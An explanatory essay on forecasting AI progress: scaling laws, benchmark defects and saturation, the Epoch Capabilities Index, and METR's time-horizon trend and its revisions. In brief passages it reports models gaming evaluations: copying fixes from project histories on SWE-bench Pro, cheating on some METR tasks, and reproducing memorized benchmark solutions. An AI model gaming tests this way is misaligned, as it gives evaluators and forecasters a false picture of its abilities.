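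OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by extrapolating from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows an accurate prediction for one group and describes four others as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI could not make such a forecast for every task. In the hindsight neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests otherwise. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

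Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning is usually the reason scaling laws seem to fail for very small models. Researchers with smaller budgets have often concluded that the laws don't work at all at that scale. The team fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't see a law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

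Small models need more attempts to find good settings because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With 16 random attempts, a researcher would miss the good settings about 27% of the time at the smaller size but only 0.5% of the time at the larger one. If every size gets the same number of attempts, the small models will tend to be further from their best loss, which tilts the curve the same way Kaplan's long warmup did.

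This is encouraging for researchers who can run only small experiments, but E is still uncertain. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range. The design with normalisation before each main computation did better near the data. In the extrapolation, the other design eventually overtook it when each had its own E, but not when both shared one. The data were good enough to show which design was better at the sizes tested, but not which would be better at a much larger scale.

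### From loss to scores on tasks

Few people care about training loss for its own sake. To predict a score, a forecaster needs a second curve linking loss to performance on a downstream task. In the best case, the two have a relation such as

score = u × e^(vx) + w

where x measures the model's loss on some validation text and u, v and w are constants. Researchers often call this linear scaling, because the score follows a straight line once they transform the loss in this way.

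Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined how scores changed with loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, and found a close linear fit for 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

The researchers also found that apparently minor choices, such as which text they used to measure loss, could change the result. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on one of those collections. When they measured loss on computer code instead, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same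 switch reversed which collection looked better.

Another comparison covered ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one study, apparently because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

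The BoolQ result is a reason not to treat 39% as a general success rate. If every model in a study is too weak to do a task, the scores will show no trend, even if stronger models would improve predictably. The 39% also comes from one collection of fairly small models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that the two projects they used may share biases. Still, the tasks were well known and the training datasets were ordinary, so a forecaster needs evidence that a particular task scales predictably before extending its curve.

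Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from the same data in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They predicted larger models' average error across a set of tasks from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The two conclusions are compatible because, as Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues point out in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Gadre and colleagues claimed predictability only for averages over carefully selected tasks.

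Averaging scores across tasks reduces noise and smooths out jumps. If each of 20 tasks has an independent error of 5 percentage points, the average has an error of only about 1.1. Now suppose that each task leaps from 25% to 75% at a different level of loss. Nobody could predict any one leap from that task's earlier scores, but the average rises in 20 steps of 2.5 points. However, a forecaster can't tell from the average which task will jump next. That may be acceptable in a forecast of general ability, but it is a problem when forecasting one dangerous skill.

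Another approach is to predict a smoother measure than accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets and measured how much probability each model gave to the right answer. They found that they could convert a loss L₀ on one dataset into a loss L₁ on another with a formula of the form

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^k + E₁

where K and k are constants and E₀ and E₁ are the floors of the two losses. The main form of this conversion, between models that trained on different datasets, held for larger models with about 20 times the compute of any in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that a model's loss on other kinds of text stayed a roughly constant distance above its loss on its own. With more varied data, the relation often curved. For models that had trained mostly on English, for example, further improvement in English brought less and less improvement on code.

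The formula also depends on knowing what the models trained on. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same sources. With equal compute, the two series had different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Publicly available models with similar average losses also had different task scores. Ge and colleagues improved their predictions by weighting some tokens more than others, since predicting a name or a number correctly may be better evidence of a particular ability than predicting "the" correctly. Their mean squared errors were around 0.001, equivalent to errors of about three percentage points.

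In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used published benchmark results from many model families instead of training new models. They reduced these results to a few underlying dimensions of ability. Within a family, these dimensions rise regularly with compute, but families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The researchers then predicted scores on harder tasks from a model's position on these dimensions. This method lets forecasters use a much wider range of models than one laboratory could afford to train, but they have to assume that the published tests capture the abilities that matter for the new task, and that different families convert those abilities into scores in the same way.

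### Sudden abilities, or unforgiving tests?

Researchers have long argued about the jumps in some of these curves. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models failed almost completely at certain arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters. By this definition, forecasters could not predict an emergent ability simply by extending smaller models' scores.

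Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, every token has to be right, and a model has the same independent chance p of getting each one. Its chance of a correct answer is p²⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a correct 20-token answer |
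|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% |

Per-token accuracy improves in equal steps, but the chance of a correct answer roughly triples with each step. A weaker model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 would get fewer than one answer in 1,000 right and would probably score zero on a 100-question test. Someone who saw only the test scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, much of the sudden improvement became gradual.

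OpenAI used a similar idea for HumanEval, with a formula that predicted the logarithm of the success rate instead of the rate itself. In the 20-token example, the logarithm of the chance of success is 20 × log p, which rises in nearly equal steps across the table. This may also be why OpenAI left out the hardest problems. If small models never solve a problem, their measured success rate is zero, which has no logarithm.

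The choice of metric seems to explain many jumps, but accounting for it doesn't make every ability predictable. Tokens in a real answer are not independent, and a forecaster may not know how many steps a task requires. On multiple-choice tests, loss on the right answer can improve while accuracy falls. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the best wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40% and so chooses the wrong one. Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" after researchers changed the metric.

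The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether something inside the models changes abruptly, and a smoother metric is good evidence that it often doesn't. Wei and colleagues ask what people can foresee from small models' scores. A company that needs a complete working program gets little value from one that is 95% right, so the abrupt curve may be the one that matters to it. The smooth metric helps the company prepare only if someone has worked out how scores for partial success relate to the rate of complete success.

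### Curves for reinforcement learning

Predicting text is no longer the only stage of training that uses large amounts of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied how this scales in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve, with compute (not time) on the horizontal axis:

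score = S + (R − S) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

S is the starting score, R is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. For example, suppose S is 20%, R is 60%, and s is 1. The model scores 40% when C equals M. Ten times as much compute raises the score to about 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only about three points.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. When compute C is far below the midpoint M, the gain is approximately (R − S) × (C/M)^s, so a high ceiling R with a late midpoint can produce the same early results as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the result at 100,000. That was a twofold extrapolation, compared with 10,000-fold for the prediction of GPT-4's loss.

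Any curve for a percentage has to level off, so a ceiling doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't improve models much further. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices, such as how they combined and normalised the results of different attempts, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Other choices changed the ceiling itself, which was higher when they used a larger model or allowed longer answers. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to the model, set of problems and training method used to fit it.

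### What each prediction needs

All these forecasts depend on constants that researchers estimate from past runs, and on conditions that have to stay the same in the larger one:

| Prediction | Constants to estimate | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from model size and data | E, A, B, a, b | Type of data, model design, parameter counting, quality of tuning |
| Loss from compute alone | Floor, coefficient, exponent | The same, plus how developers divide compute between size and data |
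| Loss on one dataset from loss on another | K, k and two floors | Both datasets, model design, training method |
| Task score from loss | u, v, w | Training data, validation text, format and scoring of the task |
| Task score from other benchmarks | Weights of each ability, efficiency of each model family, link to the new task | The relation between tests across families |
| Score after reinforcement learning | S, R, M, s | Starting model, problems, training method |

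Developers try to improve most of the things in the last column. Each new generation of models may have better data, a different design and a new training method, so a scaling law from the previous generation can accurately predict how a larger version of the old recipe would perform but still underestimate the next model.

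## Do benchmark scores from different years measure the same thing?

A scaling law covers one training recipe, while a capability trend that runs for several years covers many recipes and usually several benchmarks, so a forecaster can mistake a change in the tests for progress in the models. An error that stays the same every year doesn't change the trend's slope. But if a test inflates scores by 5 more points each year, it adds 5 points a year of false growth, and extrapolating the trend repeats that error for every future year.

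### How the instrument changes

The most familiar problem is saturation. Once models had passed 86% on MMLU, later models could gain at most 14 points. If a model scores 88% and each new generation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, the next three scores are about 95%, 98% and 99%. On a chart, progress would seem to almost stop, even though the odds improved by the same factor each time.

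Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to fix a reported fault, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", whose name a model could only guess.

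That share comes to 82 of the 138 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and this apparent slowdown may have been due more to the ceiling than to the models.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce either the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number.

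The audit doesn't establish how many points came from memorization, but 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain over the previous six months. Leaks can also steepen a trend, because newer models probably train on more text that discusses the benchmark.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the new test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas the old one used only Python, so a score of 60% on one doesn't mean the same as 60% on the other. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.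 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Scores can also change when the questions stay the same but the harness changes. The harness is the software around a model, including its tools, prompts and memory management. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. If an upgrade like this raised every model's score by five points, a series that mixed results from before and after it would show a five-point gain without any improvement in the models.

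An organisation that runs its own tests can avoid this by retesting older models with the new harness. That is harder with scores from other sources. Epoch AI acknowledges that the outside results in its data generally don't use the same harness for different models, even on the same benchmark.

Scores also depend on the budget a model is given. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, allowing five attempts and counting any success raises its score to 83%.

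### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to get around the short life of benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of capability.

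C, D and α can't be observed directly, so the researchers estimated them. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and searched for the values that best reproduced those scores. The data alone can't fix the scale, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every α. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

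A small invented example shows how models that take both tests connect them. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and two models have these scores:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |

The log-odds of a score equal α × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The old benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so a model's log-odds on it equal its capability, which is 1 for Model X and 2 for Model Y. Model Y scores 50% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model X scores 12%, which is log-odds of about −2. Its capability is one unit below the difficulty, so the new benchmark's slope is about 2.

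Suppose a newer model, Z, takes only the new benchmark and scores 88%. The log-odds of that score are 2, so Z's capability is 2 + 2/2 = 3. The formula also predicts that Z would score 95% on the old benchmark, only 7 points above Y, although the two models are 38 points apart on the new one.

With so few models, the link is sensitive to small changes in one model's score. If the new benchmark has 100 questions and Model X gets five fewer right, the estimated slope rises from 2 to about 2.6. Z's estimated capability then falls from 3 to about 2.8, which reduces the estimated progress from Y to Z by almost a quarter. Having many models in common reduces this error, and the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

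The ECI comes from the same approach. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of uncertainty for each estimate. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models were about 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points. The ranges are fairly wide. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. The width of that range, 6 points, equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

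When the researchers repeatedly dropped random groups of benchmarks, their estimate of annual growth mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the main estimate of 0.55. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which major developers had published scores than on those for which they hadn't. That difference is equivalent to less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about selective reporting, but it doesn't directly test for leaked questions, which can also turn up in benchmarks that developers never mention.

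A single capability score also can't show that models have different strengths. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If most new benchmarks test programming, models that are good at programming will score increasingly well on the index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, gives each model four ability scores instead of one and adds human results, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Four scores may describe models better, but a forecaster then has to project four trends from the same limited data.

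### The projection to October 2028

Among models that set a new record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI extended this line by three years and projected a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. To make that number easier to interpret, the researchers fitted a relation between capability and METR's time horizon:

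time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The relation explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gave a projected time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. At the slowest growth rate in the interval, capability would reach 4.0 by October 2028, and the formula gives about 440 hours. That equals 2.6 weeks only if every hour of the week counts. On this reading, 17 weeks is about 2,860 hours, or 18 months of full-time work at 160 hours a month. Treating it as four months of full-time work would understate the forecast more than fourfold.

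The exponent also magnifies small differences, so adding 0.2 units doubles the projected horizon. Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, which corresponds to about 1,330 hours. The paper rounds the projection to 4.4 in one place and 4.5 in another, and only 4.5 leads to 17 weeks.

The interval is probably too narrow. It varies only the growth rate, so it leaves out any error in the relation between capability and time horizon, as well as the effect of the starting date. When the researchers added their sparser data from before 2023, growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the projection fell to about 3.8. The same formula converts that to about 210 hours, less than half the lower end of the original interval. The researchers considered the early data less reliable, which is a fair reason to prefer the later start, but the starting date still affects the projection more than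 the published range suggests.

The researchers call the forecast naive and warn that it does not account for what drives the trend. Slower growth in training compute could slow progress in capabilities, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

### How good are the links?

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether the public record contains enough overlapping measurements to support forecasts that give dates. It is a single-author preprint, and its percentages describe a selected sample of 62 AI systems, not the whole field.

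Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with openly available weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. The 26 systems with METR horizons were all closed, and most closed systems had no public compute estimate. A forecaster who wants to relate time horizons to compute instead of dates has to rely on those seven closed systems.

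Costa also compared results from before and after METR changed some of the tasks in its benchmark. He took seven models with results on both versions, plotted the logarithms of their new time horizons against those of their old ones, and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 7 months would become 5.8 months. Joining old results for early models to new results for later ones would therefore mix two growth rates.

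Seven models are too few to measure this precisely. Costa calculated that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is around 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models scored on both of METR's versions, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. For MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, it would take about 23. A 10% error in the growth rate compounds over time. If a capability's true doubling time is four months, it doubles 12 times in four years. A forecaster who overstates the growth rate by 10% expects 13.2 doublings and projects a level 2.3 times too high.

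Besides testing more models, testers could deliberately choose models from across the whole range of scores, which Costa notes could considerably change the number required. In practice, they would need to run old and weak models on new benchmarks. This work brings little publicity, but it would make long trends much more trustworthy.

The link can also depend on how an analyst expresses the scores. For six models that took both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using logarithms. An analyst using log-odds could conclude that the new test only shifts the old scale, while one using percentages would conclude that the new test stretches the scale.

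Costa's last finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon work. The 52 may be two results for each of 26 models, one for the 50% horizon and one for the 80% horizon. If so, counting each model once would reduce METR's share to about 58%, which is still high. Relying on one organisation has an advantage, because it can test every model in a similar way. But the results also share the same tasks and methods, so the 26 models do not independently confirm that METR's chart is right.

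### Does a point have a fixed size?

Even with better links, we can't tell how much ability a point represents, because benchmark scores have no natural unit. Benchmark designers decide how many questions to write at each level of difficulty. Scores jump when models reach a level with many questions and barely move when they reach one with few. A faster or slower rise in scores therefore reflects how the questions are spaced in difficulty as well as how quickly the models improve.

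Stitching benchmarks together doesn't remove this problem. Define K = e^C and J = e^D, and the formula for a score becomes

score = K^α / (K^α + J^α)

Measuring capability by K = e^C instead of C gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. But when C rises linearly by 0.55 a year, K grows exponentially, by a factor of 1.7 a year. No set of scores can show which is the true measure of capability, because both fit equally well.

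Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Under the formula, equal gains multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Test scores can't establish whether those gains are equally impressive, which is a matter of judgement.

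Several findings hold despite this objection. C and K give the same ranking of models and the same date on which a model first reached a particular score. Sudden changes of pace also appear on both scales. If f(C) is any smooth rescaling of capability, its growth rate is f′(C) × dC/dt. When dC/dt doubles overnight, f′(C) is the same just before and just after, so the growth rate doubles on the new scale as well. A gradual acceleration over several years may not appear on the new scale, because f′(C) can change along the way. Even a sudden break is convincing evidence of a change in pace only if the scale itself has no break at that point, which is hard to guarantee when new kinds of benchmark arrive at the same time as new kinds of model.

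One reply is to measure capability in hours of human work. Hours are a real unit, and an employer can use them to judge whether a model can take over a 40-hour task. But the number of hours depends on the worker. METR found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. Hours are also a strange measure of ability, because a rise in a model's time horizon from 8 to 16 hours counts for as much as all the earlier progress from zero to 8. Forecasters usually avoid this by taking logarithms, but then they have again chosen the scale on which growth looks steady.

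Revenue is another candidate, and it is closer to what many people want to know. It measures what customers will pay for AI, and a dollar is worth the same whichever model it comes from. However, revenue depends on prices and competition as well as on capability. If a developer cuts its price by 90% and customers use the model five times as much, its revenue halves. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how quickly models are improving, though it is a sensible target for an economic forecast.

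A forecaster can also choose a scale that makes past growth linear and extend the line. The line may still predict well, but a suitable rescaling can straighten any series that only rises, so the straightness alone is not evidence of steady progress. It becomes informative if new results keep falling on the line after the forecaster has fixed the scale. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem because it estimates capability without using release dates, and record-setting models still followed a roughly straight line over time. But its data begin in 2023, and a line that bends in April 2024 also fits them.

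## How is the time-horizon trend measured, and what does it assume?

A time horizon is measured in a real unit, hours of human work, but METR has to estimate it indirectly. It uses about a thousand attempts by each model at tasks, most of which people have also attempted. The estimate depends on who those people were, which tasks METR included and how it scored the results.

### From tasks to a horizon

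METR starts by collecting tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take seconds and others more than a day. Each has written instructions, such as "train this classifier", and a program that scores the result. The tasks are self-contained, so someone who has never seen the codebase can attempt them.

METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task typically has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. For 29% of the tasks,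 METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR chooses a harness using a small set of practice tasks, then has the model make six independent attempts at each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text. The time the model takes doesn't affect the result, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

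The model's successes and failures then go into a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall when task length doubles. At p = 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the log-odds are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

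Suppose an invented model has these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 32 minutes | 65% | 0.6 |
| 128 minutes | 35% | −0.6 |
| 512 minutes | 14% | −1.8 |

The log-odds fall by 1.2 when task length quadruples, which is two doublings, so β is 0.6. They reach zero halfway between 32 and 128 minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is 64 minutes, the 50% horizon. Since log₂(64) is 6, α is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The log-odds of 80% success are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((3.6 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so a computer finds the α and β that fit them best. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the fit.

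Models tend to succeed consistently on some tasks near their 50% horizon and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, and METR learns much less from six attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of six tasks.

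Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. If the invented model's successor appeared a year later with a horizon of 512 minutes, the horizon would have grown eightfold, which is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding and doesn't follow from the formula. The line depends on which models METR tested. In August 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

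Extending this line assumes that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for machines, and that β is similar enough across models for their horizons to be comparable. It also assumes that new tasks will resemble the old ones and that the scoring rules will stay the same. METR's revisions are a good test of how much the choice of tasks matters.

### How the estimates changed

The first version of METR's time-horizon measurement, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks. The time horizon's doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

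| Models included | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold growth a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

Forecasts depend heavily on which row's doubling time is used. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 3.3 doublings. That is 21 months at the rate since 2019, but under 10 months at Time Horizon 1.1's rate since 2024.

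The top row is the same in both versions partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The revision mostly changed the estimates for later models. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Measured progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 therefore rose from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, although neither model had changed. Costa measured the same stretching of the scale with seven models. According to METR, the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity. The ranges for the doubling time since 2023 overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days in the old version and 107 to 161 in the new one.

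At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. But METR found very small differences when it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and it attributes little of the revision to the software.

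On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve's coefficients small. Penalizing the slope β flattens the curve, which matters most for strong models. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, its log-odds there are 2.2, so its 50% horizon is about 13 hours with a β of 0.6 and 21 hours with a β of 0.5. In a note on modelling assumptions that month, METR put the effect of the correction at up to 20% for recent models.

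By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 11 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein stressing how noisy the measurement is. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

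### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, which they describe in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as "getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

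The new doubling time is about 3.6 months (around 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. That is slower than Time Horizon 1.1's rate since 2024 and faster than its rate since 2023. Changes to the tasks could explain the difference, so it doesn't establish a slowdown. The January revision changed the rate since 2023 by a fifth even though most of the tasks stayed the same, and the November update changed the tasks more. To separate a change in the models from a change in the test, a forecaster would have to compare the same models over the same period on both suites.

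The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates because they are hard to measure. Timing four people on a 200-hour task would take 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, and some would probably fail. Human timings were already scarce in January, when METR had them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Longer tasks keep models from succeeding at everything, but they make the top of the trend depend more on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

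The update also includes AI research tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned claims about AI's abilities, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

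Designing evaluations is therefore the kind of task for which Erdil distrusts extrapolation. A model might produce its first useful design next year or much later, and the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't help predict which. Designing a good evaluation is hard, so it would also help to know how often experienced researchers given the same assignment produce something METR's researchers would use. A low success rate would make the models' failure less striking.

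### Does human time measure difficulty?

In METR's formula, doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount, whether it goes from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a curve f that the data could shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The curve f is the same for every AI model and can't slope downwards. If it were a straight line, the formula would match METR's, except that all models share one β. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI.

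As an invented example, suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one unit in total. A one-unit gain in ability would normally double a model's horizon, but it would raise a 2-minute horizon to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

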